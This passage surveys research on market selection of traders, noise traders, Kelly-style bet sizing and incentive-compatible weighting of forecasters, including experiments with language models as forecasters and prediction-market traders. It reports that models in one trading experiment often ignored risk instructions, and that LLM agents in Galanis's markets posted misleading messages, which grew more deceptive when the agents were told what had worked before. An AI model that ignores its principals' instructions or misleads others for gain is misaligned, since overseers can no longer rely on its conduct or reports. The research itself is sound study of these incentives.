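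Kogan and colleagues also distinguish between whether traders survive and whether they influence prices. According to Massari, prices can stay wrong after inaccurate traders vanish if those traders were overconfident about assets that pay only in extremely unlikely events.

All these models use a single number, γ, for both dislike of risk and reluctance to shift consumption over time. Recursive preferences use a separate number for each. Massari lists Jaroslav Borovička's 2018 model, which has recursive preferences, among those in which selection can fail even though markets are complete.

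### Skilled traders who lose to lucky ones

In Massari's large market, saving also determines whether skilled or lucky traders prevail. An urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. In each period someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, so the chance of drawing red keeps changing. Skilled traders can see inside the urn, so they always know the true chance. Each unskilled trader wrongly believes that this chance is fixed at some value, and there is one such trader for every value between 0 and 1.

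But by a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, the urn's draws have the same probabilities as those of a process that picks a chance of red at random between 0 and 1 and then keeps it fixed. The average of the unskilled traders' beliefs therefore gives every sequence of draws its true probability, so as a group they are as accurate as the skilled traders.

The two groups differ in how much they save. Each unskilled trader thinks the market underprices the sequences they expect, and so anticipates a high return. If γ is below 1, this anticipated return makes them save more, like the optimist in Blume and Easley's example. With γ = ½, the skilled group's consumption relative to the unskilled group's shrinks like 1/√t, falling to a tenth each time the number of draws grows a hundredfold. The wealth goes to the unskilled traders whose guess happens to match the proportion of red draws. Prices still become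 correct, because the richest traders' guesses match the contents of the urn. With γ above 1, the skilled traders win.

This result requires an unlimited variety of traders, because with a finite number of fixed guesses, the chance that any guess exactly matches the urn's long-run proportion is zero.

### The dispute over noise traders

Noise traders trade on information unrelated to an asset's value. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued in two papers that markets may not get rid of them. In 1990, they showed that noise traders can earn higher expected returns than rational traders by taking more risk. Their model fixed the number of noise traders in advance, though, so it couldn't show that noise traders would survive. In 1991, they argued that noise traders would survive as a group. Each one is likely to do badly, but a few will be very lucky, and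 their gains could keep the group's share of wealth rising.

Blume and Easley replied with a simpler model. Each trader repeatedly bets on its own coin at even odds, dividing what it saves between heads and tails. A trader with discount factor β who believes that heads has probability q multiplies its wealth by (2βq)^(1/γ) after heads and by (2β(1 − q))^(1/γ) after tails. The log ratio of two traders' wealth therefore drifts at a rate equal to the difference between their relative entropies, divided by γ. (The survey prints 1/(1 − γ) where this calculation gives 1/γ.) In this model, the more accurate of two traders always ends up richer in the long run.

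Suppose the coins land heads 60% of the time, traders have logarithmic utility, and they consume almost nothing. An accurate trader puts 60% of its money on heads, so it gains 20% after heads and loses 20% after tails. A noise trader who believes the chance of heads is 90% gains 80% after heads and loses 80% after tails. The noise trader's expected gain is 16% a round, compared with 4% for the accurate trader. But its expected log growth is −0.29, so over many rounds a typical noise trader's wealth shrinks by about a quarter per round.

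The average wealth of noise traders can keep growing at 16% only if some of them see heads about 93% of the time. The probability that a trader does so over t rounds falls roughly like e^(−0.288t). A population of a million can be expected to include such a trader for about 48 rounds, and a population of a billion for about 72. After 1,000 rounds, even the luckiest of a million noise traders would almost certainly have less than a trillionth of its starting wealth.

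So the answer depends on the order of the limits. Noise traders end up with all the wealth if the number of traders goes to infinity before time does, but they vanish if time goes to infinity first, however many there were. Blume and Easley argue that only the second order makes sense, because real populations are finite. They also object that the 1991 paper took prices as given. If noise traders came to dominate a market, prices would reflect their beliefs and rational traders could exploit them.

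The reply is convincing about the very long run, but a large crowd of noise traders may still be richer than the accurate traders for dozens of rounds. The reply also assumes that no new traders arrive. The fixed population in the 1990 paper may reasonably describe a market where newcomers replace the traders who go broke.

### Accurate traders who stake too much

A trader can also know the exact probability and still go broke. Take the same coin at even odds, and suppose a trader stakes a fraction f of its wealth on heads each round. Its wealth grows at an average rate of

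0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

nats a round.

| Belief about heads (truth: 60%) | Stake on heads | Growth per round, in nats | Typical result of $1 after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% of wealth | −0.034 | $0.03 |
| 60% | 20% of wealth | +0.020 | $7.49 |
| 55% | 10% of wealth | +0.015 | $4.50 |

The trader in the first row has perfect beliefs and makes an expected profit of 10% a round, but loses nearly everything. The trader in the last row underestimates its advantage and does well. At these odds, any stake above about 39% of wealth leads to ruin in the long run.

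*On convergence of forecasts in prediction markets* (Badulina, Shatilovich and Zhitlukhin, 2024) proves a theorem about pooled betting, where the people who backed the right outcome share all the money staked. A trader who divides its stakes according to the true probabilities survives whatever fraction of its wealth it bets, and whatever the other traders do. This doesn't contradict the result above, because the trader in the theorem bets on every outcome. If it stakes half its wealth at even odds, with 60% of the stake on heads and 40% on tails, it gains 10% after heads and loses 10% after tails, like the cautious trader in the last row. Splitting the stake limits its losses automatically, so it doesn't have to choose the right bet size, as a trader who backs only one outcome does.

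### When nobody is right

Under the theorems so far, if no trader has correct beliefs, either the least inaccurate one ends up with all the wealth, or several equally inaccurate ones survive and the price swings between their beliefs. But the price can be more accurate than any trader.

Suppose the true chance of rain is 60% and two bettors believe it is 70% and 30%. If both make full Kelly bets, the first ends up with all the wealth and the price settles at 70%. If both bet only a fifth of the Kelly amount, each acts on a weighted average of its own belief (one fifth) and the market price (four fifths). When the price is 70%, the second bettor acts as if it believed 62%, which is closer to the truth than 70%, so it gains wealth and the price falls. When the price is 60%, the two act on 62% and 54%, so the first gains wealth and the price rises. These effects balance at a price of about 62%.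 Both bettors survive, and although the price keeps moving, on average it is closer to the truth than either bettor's belief.

This requires that their errors lie on opposite sides of the truth and that the bettors defer enough to the price. If they bet half the Kelly amount instead, the balance point is barely below 70%. Giulio Bottazzi and Daniele Giachini found in 2019 that several such bettors can survive together, but that the price isn't always closer to the truth than every survivor's beliefs are. Pietro Dindo and Massari showed in 2020 that prices can be more accurate than the most accurate trader if traders learn naively from prices, as these two do.

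Learning from the most successful trader works much less well. *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari, 2017) considers a market with two equally inaccurate traders who keep overtaking each other, and a third who always copies the richer one. The copier switches only after the lead changes, so it misses the gains that put the new leader ahead. These losses add up with each switch, and the copier vanishes even though trading costs nothing.

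A trader with no opinion of its own, who adopts the market price as its belief, can do far better. According to Massari, if the lead keeps changing and everyone has a γ above 1, this trader ends up with all the wealth, because disagreement makes the other traders save less as a group than this trader does. If everyone has a γ below 1, it vanishes instead.

Traders can also copy the market price for free, whereas gathering information usually costs money. Blume and Easley's survey cites a 2005 model by Emanuela Sciubba in which informed traders pay for their information and uninformed traders survive.

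Even where selection favours the smallest error, the survivor's beliefs may not look sensible. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, modelled traders who estimate how fast the economy is growing, partly from a public signal. A trader who wrongly dismisses the signal as noise can outlast one who is badly overconfident in it. So can some traders who think the signal points the wrong way.

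### Who leaves real markets

Traders in these models never choose to stop trading, but real traders do, and they withdraw their money when they leave. In *Are the least successful traders those most likely to exit the market?*, Ma, Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues examined 5,164 clients of a British brokerage who bet on short-term movements of the British and German stock indices between 2006 and 2012. Only a quarter of these clients made money on their average trade.

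Ma and colleagues measured each client's success by the Sharpe ratio, the average profit per trade divided by its standard deviation. The worst traders quit sooner than those who broke even, as the selection hypothesis predicts, but so did the best. On any given day, a trader with a ratio of −1 was about 7% more likely to quit than one who broke even, and one with a ratio of +1 was 32% more likely. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern among 22,481 clients of another British brokerage and 18,910 clients of a South African one. They suggest that successful traders leave to protect their profits.

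For most traders, however, the effect was tiny. The middle 60% of the original clients had ratios between −0.19 and 0.02, and in that range the estimates imply differences in quitting of less than 2%. Part of the V may also be a statistical artefact, because people who quit after a few trades have the noisiest records and so are more likely to have extreme ratios in either direction. The study is better evidence that success did little to keep traders in the market than that success drove them out.

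It also bears on the dispute over noise traders. Clients who made the well-known mistake of selling winning positions quickly and holding on to losing ones tended to quit sooner. But new bad traders were arriving at the same time. Later groups of newcomers were less disciplined than earlier ones, and the proportion of noise traders rose during the financial crisis of 2008–09.

### Language models that forecast well but trade badly

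Language models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can record a model's forecasts and then try different ways of betting on them. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gave models the same news and market prices for 1,367 real events, and measured both the accuracy of their forecasts and the returns from betting on them. The best models forecast about as well as the market but did not break even, according to a summary in *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

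Models that make their own trades have done worse. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment called Prediction Arena, which gave six frontier models $10,000 each to trade for 57 days on Kalshi, an American prediction market. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their money. The models often ignored instructions about risk, and only limits built into the software worked. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that the same models lost an average of only 1.1% on Polymarket, another prediction market, compared with 22.6% on Kalshi. This difference suggests that the losses reflect the choice of markets and the timing and size of the bets, as well as the quality of the forecasts.

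A little algebra shows how accuracy and profit come apart. Suppose the true probability of an event is π, the price of a ticket that pays $1 if it happens is q, and a forecaster who believes p buys p − q tickets (or bets against the event if this is negative). Its expected profit is

(p − q)(π − q) = ½[(q − π)² − (p − π)²] + ½(p − q)²

The term in square brackets is the forecaster's advantage over the market on the Brier score. The last term depends only on how far the forecaster disagrees with the price, and it is never negative. A forecaster who is more accurate than the market therefore makes an expected profit with this rule, before fees, but a less accurate one may too. With two outcomes, the forecast only has to be on the same side of the price as the true probability. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the true probability is 60%, the price is 50 cents, and a forecaster who says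 90% makes money despite being less accurate than the market. A forecaster who said 45% would be much closer to the truth but would lose money by betting against the event.

Gu and colleagues proved a general version of this formula for every proper scoring rule and tested it on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models, using recorded market prices. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both more accurate than the market and returned 29% and 27% with bets sized by the Brier rule. One version of GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market but still returned 17%, because its forecasts differed so much from the market price. When they applied full Kelly betting to the forecasts of five leading models, four of the models, including Claude Fable 5, lost their entire stake, while GPT-5.6 Sol made more than twelve times its money. Kelly betting is based on the forecast being exactly right, so a few overconfident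 forecasts are enough to ruin the bettor.

These were simulations in which bets did not move prices. Gu and colleagues also let Gemini 3 trade $200 of real money on Kalshi, and it had $361 after 26 days, an 80% return. The return was only 24% without the three best and three worst trades, so the gain depended heavily on a few bets.

Wang and colleagues replayed one set of archived forecasts under different betting rules. Staking $10 on every forecast that looked profitable lost 10.7%. Staking more when the forecast disagreed more with the price lost 55.5%. Their own system, which rejected some trades and bet a quarter of the Kelly amount on the rest, gained 15.9%. There were fewer than 60 trades, though. The gain can hardly have come from accuracy, because the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time.

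Training a model to forecast better may not help it trade. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Youwon Jang and colleagues, who trained an agent to predict outcomes correctly. Its accuracy improved but its returns got worse, and the most accurate version lost 14.8%.

Traders whose probabilities contradict one another are open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose them money whatever happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, answered 14 related questions about a stock's price on each of 100 occasions. A bettor could have made a riskless profit from these answers, averaging 0.2% of the money staked and reaching at least 1% on six occasions. These profits are small, but a trader that made this mistake in every round would steadily lose money to anyone who noticed.

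More accurate forecasts can still be more profitable. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares forecasts of the 2024 American elections by their Brier scores and by the returns from betting on them. For the national presidential race and the battleground states, both measures ranked prediction markets first, bookmakers second and poll-based statistical models last. None of the poll-based models would have made money against Kalshi in the presidential contests. In the Senate races, however, FiveThirtyEight's model would have earned 5 cents per dollar staked, while *The Economist*'s would have lost 7.

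## Weighting forecasters by past scores, and when that rewards misreporting

A language model that forecasts well but bets badly might do better in a pool like the company's, where a formula adjusts the weights and no agent has to decide how much to stake. But the formula relies on what the agents report, and under several popular formulas an agent gains weight by reporting something it does not believe.

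### Multiplicative weights

Computer scientists study such pools under the name "prediction with expert advice", where an expert is any source of forecasts, however ignorant. In each round the experts report, and the pool either averages their forecasts or follows one expert, which it picks at random with probability equal to the expert's weight. After the outcome, each report incurs a loss, such as its Brier penalty. There are two common ways to update the weights:

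Hedge: new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss)

Multiplicative weights update: new weight = old weight × (1 − η × loss)

The pool then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The learning rate, η, determines how much a single round affects the weights. When η is small, the two rules are almost identical.

Bayes' theorem is a special case of Hedge. With log loss and η = 1, the multiplier e^(−loss) is the probability the expert gave to the outcome, so the weights again behave like the probabilities of rival hypotheses.

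With other losses the weights no longer have this meaning, but the pool's regret is still bounded. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and η is chosen to suit the number of rounds, T, and the number of experts, K, regret is at most about 2√(T ln K). With ten experts, the bound is about 96 points over 1,000 rounds (0.1 a round) and 960 points over 100,000 rounds (0.01 a round). The bound holds whatever the outcomes are, and its per-round value approaches zero as T grows. If the pool averages forecasts and uses the Brier penalty, a suitable η keeps Hedge's total regret below a fixed multiple of ln K, however large T is.

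This guarantee compares the pool with the expert whose reports were most accurate. If the best-informed expert misreports, the pool can do as well as the best reports and still not use what that expert knows. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, asked what happens when experts choose their reports to increase their weight in the pool. Their main example was FiveThirtyEight, a website that averaged opinion polls and published ratings of the pollsters, which could affect a pollster's business. They also mention that some weather forecasters report a 5% chance of rain as 25%, because the public dislikes unexpected rain.

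### Rounding to gain weight

If the pool uses absolute loss, the distance between the forecast r and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry), an expert again does best by rounding its belief to 0% or 100%. Minimizing this loss is the same as maximizing the improper payment described earlier, which is r points if it rains and 1 − r if it does not. An expert that believes rain is 60% likely expects a loss of 0.48 if it reports 60% and 0.40 if it reports 100%.

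Roughgarden and Schrijvers show how scoring experts by absolute loss can damage a forecast, because it rewards them for rounding their beliefs to 0 or 1. Suppose one expert believes that an event is 49% likely and another is certain that it will happen. Their average belief is 74.5%, which favours the event. But the first expert reports 0 and the second reports 1, so the pool has to break the tie arbitrarily. This mattered in practice because FiveThirtyEight's ratings at the time relied mainly on absolute loss.

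Multiplying each expert's weight by a proper scoring rule removes the incentive to misreport. An expert maximizing its expected weight picks the report with the highest expected multiplier, and by definition that report is its belief exactly when the multiplier is a proper score. Roughgarden and Schrijvers call this update incentive-compatible, meaning that honest reporting is each expert's best strategy. They also found that colluding experts cannot increase their total expected weight by misreporting, because the total is greatest when each expert maximizes its own. The multiplicative weights update with the Brier penalty is incentive-compatible, but Hedge with the same penalty is not, because the exponential of a proper score is generally not proper.

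The problem is harder when the pool itself has to minimize absolute loss. With honest experts, a pool that must answer yes or no loses at most about twice as much as the best expert in the long run, and a pool that may randomize its answer has vanishing regret. When experts round their beliefs, the yes-or-no pool can lose four times as much as the best expert's beliefs would have lost. For example, an expert who believes an event has a 49.9% chance but reports 0 loses a full point if it happens, while reporting the belief would have lost only about half a point. Roughgarden and Schrijvers found a proper update that reduces the factor to 2 + √2, or about 3.4, and a randomized version with a factor of 2.62. They also proved, under mild technical conditions, that no weight-based algorithm of this kind has vanishing regret with selfish experts and absolute loss, whether or not it keeps the experts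 honest.

For honest updates, the proof depends on a mismatch between absolute loss and the strictly proper rule that sets the weights. An expert who always says 50% and one who always claims certainty but is right half the time both have an average absolute loss of 0.5 a round. A strictly proper rule must give the first expert a better score, or someone who believed 50% would have no reason to say so. Under the Brier rule, for example, their average penalties are 0.25 and 0.5. The expert who says 50% therefore gains more weight than its absolute loss justifies. If it later starts making confident mistakes, the pool keeps following it for a time proportional to how long the weight took to build up, so the extra loss never becomes negligible.

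### Competing for a share

Roughgarden and Schrijvers assumed that experts care about their weight before the pool rescales it. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues argued in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) that reputation is relative, since doubling every expert's weight leaves each one with the same influence. If experts care about their share of the total weight, even the Brier penalty does not keep them honest under the multiplicative weights update.

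For example, suppose the company's ten models have equal weights and the learning rate is 0.5. Nine models report no chance of rain, and the tenth believes the chance is 50%. If it rains, the other nine lose half their weight, so whatever weight the tenth keeps is a larger share of the total. A good score therefore raises the tenth model's share more on a wet day than on a dry one, and the model maximizes its expected share by reporting about 62%. With a learning rate of 0.05, the others' total weight hardly changes in one round, and the best report is about 51%.

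Freeman and colleagues found a solution in wagering mechanisms, in which people bet on the quality of their own forecasts and a formula divides the money among them. Nicolas Lambert and colleagues designed one in 2008 that pays each participant

wager × (1 − own loss + average loss)

where all the wagers add up to 1 and the average weights each participant's loss by its wager. The payments add up to the money wagered, so the organizer neither gains nor loses. Freeman and colleagues treat each expert's share of the weight as its money. If experts wagered everything, one bad round could nearly wipe out a good expert, which would then take a long time to recover. So each expert wagers only a fraction η of its share, which gives the weighted-score update:

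new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − average loss))

For instance, with η = 0.1, an expert that has 10% of the weight and a loss of 0.04 when the average is 0.25 moves up to 10.21%. The shares always add up to 1 without rescaling, which is what keeps experts honest. An expert's own loss enters the formula directly and through the average, so its total effect on an expert with share s is −η × s × (1 − s) × own loss. Nothing else in the formula depends on the expert's report. The expert therefore maximizes its expected share by minimizing its expected loss, which means reporting what it believes if the loss is proper.

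The regret bound follows from the same observation that gave the betting market its guarantee, that nobody can own more than everything. The best expert starts with a share of 1/K, and each round multiplies this by 1 − ηL, where L is its own loss minus the average loss. Its final share is at most 1, so the logarithms of these factors add up to at most ln K. For x up to ½, ln(1 − x) is at least −x − x². The values of L add up to minus the regret, and so

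regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT

Setting η to √(ln K / T) gives 2√(T ln K), the same bound that the ordinary update has with honest experts.

Freeman and colleagues tested the weighted-score update on forecasts of American football games from a FiveThirtyEight competition. In the 2018–19 season, 15,702 people took part and 302 of them forecast all 267 games. In random groups drawn from those 302, the weighted-score update performed almost identically to the multiplicative weights update, while Hedge beat both. Switching from multiplicative weights to the weighted-score update therefore loses little performance when the reports stay the same. The test could not show whether the switch makes people more honest, because the participants had made their forecasts for a different contest.

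### Paying for one forecast at a time

So far, every expert has given the pool a forecast in every round. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, consider an agency that can afford to hire only one forecaster per event, for $1,000. The hired forecaster researches the event and reports a probability, while the others do neither. A forecaster's income then depends on how likely the agency is to hire it again.

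The pool can estimate the missing losses by counting zero for the experts it did not hire and dividing the hired expert's loss by its probability of being hired. The estimate is right on average, but it can be enormous for an expert that the pool rarely hires, so a single bad forecast could push that expert's share below zero. Freeman and colleagues prevented negative shares by sometimes hiring at random. Experts cannot influence the random hires, so honesty remains their best policy, but regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T. Leaving constants aside, regret over a million rounds is 10,000 points instead of 1,000.

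In April 2024, Mortazavi and colleagues proved that this was a weakness of the algorithm itself, because some sequences of losses produce regret of that size however one tunes it. A month later, Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, showed that keeping experts honest does not require so much regret. They reduced each recorded loss slightly, with a larger reduction for experts that the pool seldom hires, and regret fell to about √(KT), close to the best possible even if experts would be honest without incentives. The algorithm remained incentive-compatible because each share still changed linearly with the loss. They also built an algorithm that avoids the enormous estimates by never dividing by the probability of hiring.

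### Forecasters who think ahead

These guarantees of honesty are for myopic experts, who care only about their share in the next round. A forecaster that wants to be influential in a year's time has different incentives. Under the weighted-score update, its share two weeks from now depends on the square of next week's share, because next week's share is both what it wagers and part of the average it competes against. Its share in two weeks is therefore not linear in this week's loss, so the expert may care about how variable its score is as well as its average. Freeman and colleagues found that far-sighted experts can gain by misreporting, although the gains in their examples were negligible.

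Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) proved in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* that ordinary Hedge with the Brier score keeps far-sighted experts nearly honest. If an expert's report is more than 4η away from its belief, some closer report would be better for it, whatever the other experts report and whichever future rounds it cares about. The pool's regret against the best expert's actual beliefs is then at most 2√(10T ln K).

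With ten experts and 100,000 rounds, the learning rate behind this bound is about 0.0015. Reports then stay within 0.6 percentage points of beliefs, and the average regret is at most 0.03 a round. Over 1,000 rounds, reports may differ from beliefs by up to 6 percentage points, and the bound allows a total regret of 303, even though always forecasting 50% would give a total loss of only 250. The theorem is therefore reassuring about pools that run for a very long time and change their weights slowly, but it guarantees little about the company's first few years of weekly forecasts.

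Freeman and colleagues later achieved exact honesty by adapting a lottery that Jens Witkowski and colleagues had designed for forecasting contests. For each event, the method awards one point to an expert drawn at random, with better odds for better forecasts, and it follows the expert with the most points. This keeps far-sighted experts honest, but Freeman and colleagues could not prove that the method's regret vanishes. In the football data, it did worse than the weighted-score update, especially in large pools.

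*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives a method under which honest reporting is provably optimal. In every round, the pool goes back over all the earlier rounds. For each one, it picks an expert at random and gives it a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × loss. It then follows the expert with the fewest points. An expert's report affects only its own chance of a point for that round, and fewer points are always better, so an expert gains nothing by misreporting, however far ahead it plans. Because the pool judges only one expert per past round, evidence about each expert builds up slowly. With K experts over T rounds, regret grows roughly like √(TK) instead of √(T ln K), which is about twice as much with ten experts and twelve times as much with a thousand. Komiyama and colleagues suspect,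 but have not proved, that exact truthfulness makes this extra regret unavoidable. When the pool sees only one forecast per round, their method has regret of about T^(2/3)K^(1/3).

These results on far-sighted experts all assume that an expert cannot change what its rivals will report. Frongillo and colleagues treat beliefs as fixed from the start, and Komiyama and colleagues require each expert to regard the rounds as independent. Language models that read one another's forecasts and revise their own would break these assumptions.

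### A market that pays for each correction

Prediction markets are designed for participants who learn from one another. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, described a market run by an automated market maker, which posts a probability that anyone can change. A trader who changes it from q to p receives

b ln(p/q) if the event happens, and b ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it does not

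where a negative amount is a payment to the market maker. The constant b determines how much money it takes to move the price. In effect, each trader earns the logarithmic score of its own forecast and, as *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) puts it, pays the score of the trader before. These payments cancel along the chain, so the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the first price to the last. If the price starts out equal for n outcomes, this costs at most b ln n, however many people trade.

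Suppose b is $100 and the price is 50%. A trader who believes 70% and moves the price there gains $33.65 if the event happens and loses $51.08 if it does not. The trader expects to make $8.23, which is b times the relative entropy between its belief and the old price. Its actual average profit is b times the amount by which the trade reduces the relative entropy between the true chance and the price. If the true chance is 60%, the trader has moved the price too far and loses about 25 cents on average. As in the betting market, traders who make the price more accurate by this measure make money on average.

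A trader who trades only once faces an ordinary proper scoring rule, so it should move the price to its honest belief. The same is true of a trader's last trade, because nothing the trader reveals can then be used against it. A trader who will trade again has to consider how others will react to the new price.

### Waiting and bluffing

Suppose Alice knows whether a product's software is ready, and Bob knows whether its hardware is. Each part is ready with probability ½, independently of the other. The product has a 90% chance of launching on time if both parts are ready and a 10% chance otherwise, so the market opens at 30%. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again, and b is $100.

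If Alice's software is not ready, she knows the chance is 10%. She could move the price there at once, or wait for Bob to trade on what he knows and then correct the price. She could also pretend that the software is ready by moving the price to 50%. If Bob believes her and his hardware is ready, he will raise the price to 90%, and she can then bring it down to 10% at a large profit.

| Alice's plan | Average profit on first trade | Average profit on second trade | Total |
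|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: move the price to 10% | $11.60 | $0 | $11.60 |
| Wait for Bob | $0 | $18.40 | $18.40 |
| Bluff: move the price to 50% | −$25.20 | $87.90 | $62.70 |

The second row assumes that Bob infers nothing from Alice's silence. A trader in Bob's position would soon learn to distrust her first trade, and bluffing would then earn her less. But if he trusts her, she has a reason to lie, so honest trading cannot be an equilibrium here.

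In *Gaming Prediction Markets* (2009), Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues proved that this problem depends on how the traders' information is related. Honest trading is not an equilibrium when traders hold independent pieces of information that jointly determine the outcome, as voters do before an election, but it is the only equilibrium when the truth is already fixed and each trader has separate, noisy evidence of it. Their example of the second case is a batch of products made from either good or bad materials, where each customer knows only whether their own item broke in the first month.

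The difference arises because noisy indications of the same fact partly duplicate one another. Suppose two people each have a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the market starts at 50%. With b at $100, the first to trade expects to earn $19.30 and the second only $12.60, so both want to go first. In the launch example, the first honest trader earns $10.20, averaged over what it might know, and the second earns $18.40, so both would rather wait.

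Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, turned this into a general theorem. They call pieces of information substitutes if each is worth less to someone who has the others, and complements if it is worth more. With strong enough substitutes, traders reveal what they know as soon as they can in every equilibrium, and with strong enough complements they hold back as long as possible. Part of the argument is that Bob's only trade is honest, so Alice can work out what he knows and make the final price fully informed. This fixes the total the two expect to earn, so whatever reduces Bob's profit increases Alice's. If their information is complementary, she reduces his profit by withholding hers.

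Chen and Waggoner found that, in general, no choice of scoring rule can turn an arbitrary set of information into substitutes. Chen and colleagues proposed paying less for later trades, and proved that the price then approaches its fully informed value exponentially fast. Some trades can still be dishonest. In the launch example, halving the payment for Alice's second trade would reduce the value of waiting to $9.20, which is less than she earns by being honest, but bluffing a trusting Bob would still earn her about $19. In *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, Ghoneim and Williamson (2012) designed markets in which honesty is always best but the sponsor can lose more, and showed that no smaller increase in the possible loss would be enough.

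### Language models as traders

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models bluff or delay in Hanson's market. Three agents each received private information that jointly revealed the answer to a yes-or-no question, then traded for three, six or nine rounds. Galanis chose questions for which theory predicts that rational traders will eventually bring the price to the truth, even if they trade strategically. The first 1,772 markets used eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini.

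In the typical market, the price of the correct answer was close to 1 in the two easier kinds of puzzle, 0.73 in a harder kind, and 0.50, no better than a coin toss, in the hardest. Telling the agents to maximize their profit over all future rounds instead of the current one did not significantly change accuracy. The failures therefore seem to come from poor reasoning about what other traders know rather than from bluffing.

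The agents were not very open, though. When Galanis let them post public messages, the messages were much shorter than their private notes in 99% of markets, and sometimes misleading. The agents revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, as if the market were about to close, even when it had several rounds left. They did not reveal more at their own last trade, when they had nothing to lose by being honest. Galanis concludes that they were imitating strategic behaviour without planning ahead. Telling a later set of agents what had worked in earlier markets made their messages more deceptive and did not make prices more accurate.

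More capable models earned higher profits, but their advantage was smaller when their rivals were capable too. In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Prices improved in the three easier kinds of puzzle. In the hardest kind, these models failed about as often as the earlier ones, but their markets tended to settle near 50% instead of giving the wrong answer a high probability.

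## Contests in which only the top scorers are kept

More simply, the company could keep the model with the best score and switch off the other nine. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that most real forecasting contests work much like this. Netflix offered $1 million to the team whose algorithm best predicted users' film ratings, and the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster". Population-based training, which replaces the worst models in a group with copies of the best, also selects by rank.

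Under a rule that adjusts weights in proportion to scores, a forecaster's expected share next round depends on its average score. In a winner-take-all contest, a forecaster that comes second gets no more than one that comes last. A forecaster can therefore improve its chance of winning by making its score more variable, even if its average score gets worse.

### Why variance pays

Suppose contestants forecast ten tosses of a fair coin, and the lowest total Brier penalty wins. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and gets a penalty of 0.25 per toss, or 2.5 in total, however the coin lands. A gambler says 0% or 100% at random on each toss, with a penalty of 0 when right and 1 when wrong. The gambler's expected total is 5, twice the honest forecaster's. But the gambler beats the honest forecaster if it makes no more than two mistakes, which happens in 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 of the 1,024 equally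 likely cases, or about 5.5% of the time. Among 100 independent gamblers, at least one beats the honest forecaster about 99.6% of the time.

A longer contest gets rid of these gamblers. Over 100 tosses, a gambler must make at most 24 mistakes to succeed, and the chance of that is about one in 11 million. The chance that any of 100 gamblers succeeds is only about one in 110,000. But more cautious gamblers are much harder to beat. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, considers one who says 40% or 60% at random.

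| Gambler's forecasts | Tosses | One gambler beats the honest forecaster | Best of 100 gamblers does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 10 | 5.5% | 99.6% |
| 0% or 100% | 100 | 0.000009% | 0.0009% |
| 40% or 60% | 10 | 38% | Almost always |
| 40% or 60% | 100 | 14% | Almost always |
| 40% or 60% | 1,000 | 0.07% | 7% |

To see why, suppose a gambler says 50% plus or minus d. Over n tosses, its total penalty exceeds the honest forecaster's by

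nd² − d × (times it leaned the right way − times it leaned the wrong way)

The first term is the penalty for being inaccurate. The second is luck, with a standard deviation of d√n. Halving d halves the effect of luck but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the penalty shrinks relative to luck as the gamble gets smaller. The gambler wins if its luck exceeds d√n standard deviations. The luckiest of 100 gamblers typically has about 2.5 standard deviations of luck, so the honest forecaster needs about 25 tosses for an even chance of outscoring all 100 wild gamblers, and about 600 for an even chance of outscoring 100 cautious ones.

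### When the wrong forecaster wins

These gamblers could sincerely believe their forecasts, so a contest can pick the wrong forecaster even if nobody misreports. Aldous illustrated this with a simulated tournament of 300 contestants and 100 questions, with ten questions at each true probability of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. The contestants' errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. A contestant with an error of 10 points gave forecasts that were 10 points too high or too low at random, but never outside the range from 0% to 100%.

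In one-on-one comparisons, the more accurate contestant usually won. A contestant with an error of 10 points beat one with an error of 15 points 78% of the time, and one with an error of 20 points 92% of the time. But the tournament winner was most often around the 100th most accurate of the 300 contestants, and the most accurate contestants never won.

Aldous explains that the best forecasters all give nearly the same answers and so get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants do worse on average, but their scores are more spread out, and a few of them happen to err in the direction of what occurred. The formula for the coin contest, adjusted for these questions, gives roughly the same answer as the simulation. An error of σ adds 100σ² to the expected penalty, while each standard deviation of luck takes off about 8.2σ. With 2.5 standard deviations of luck, the penalty is lowest at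 an error of about 10 points, which is the error of the 100th contestant.

The winner is still a fairly good forecaster. In this tournament, a perfect forecaster expects a total penalty of 16.75, the 100th contestant expects 17.75, and someone who always says 50% expects 25. Picking the 100th contestant therefore gives up only about an eighth of the possible improvement over always saying 50%.

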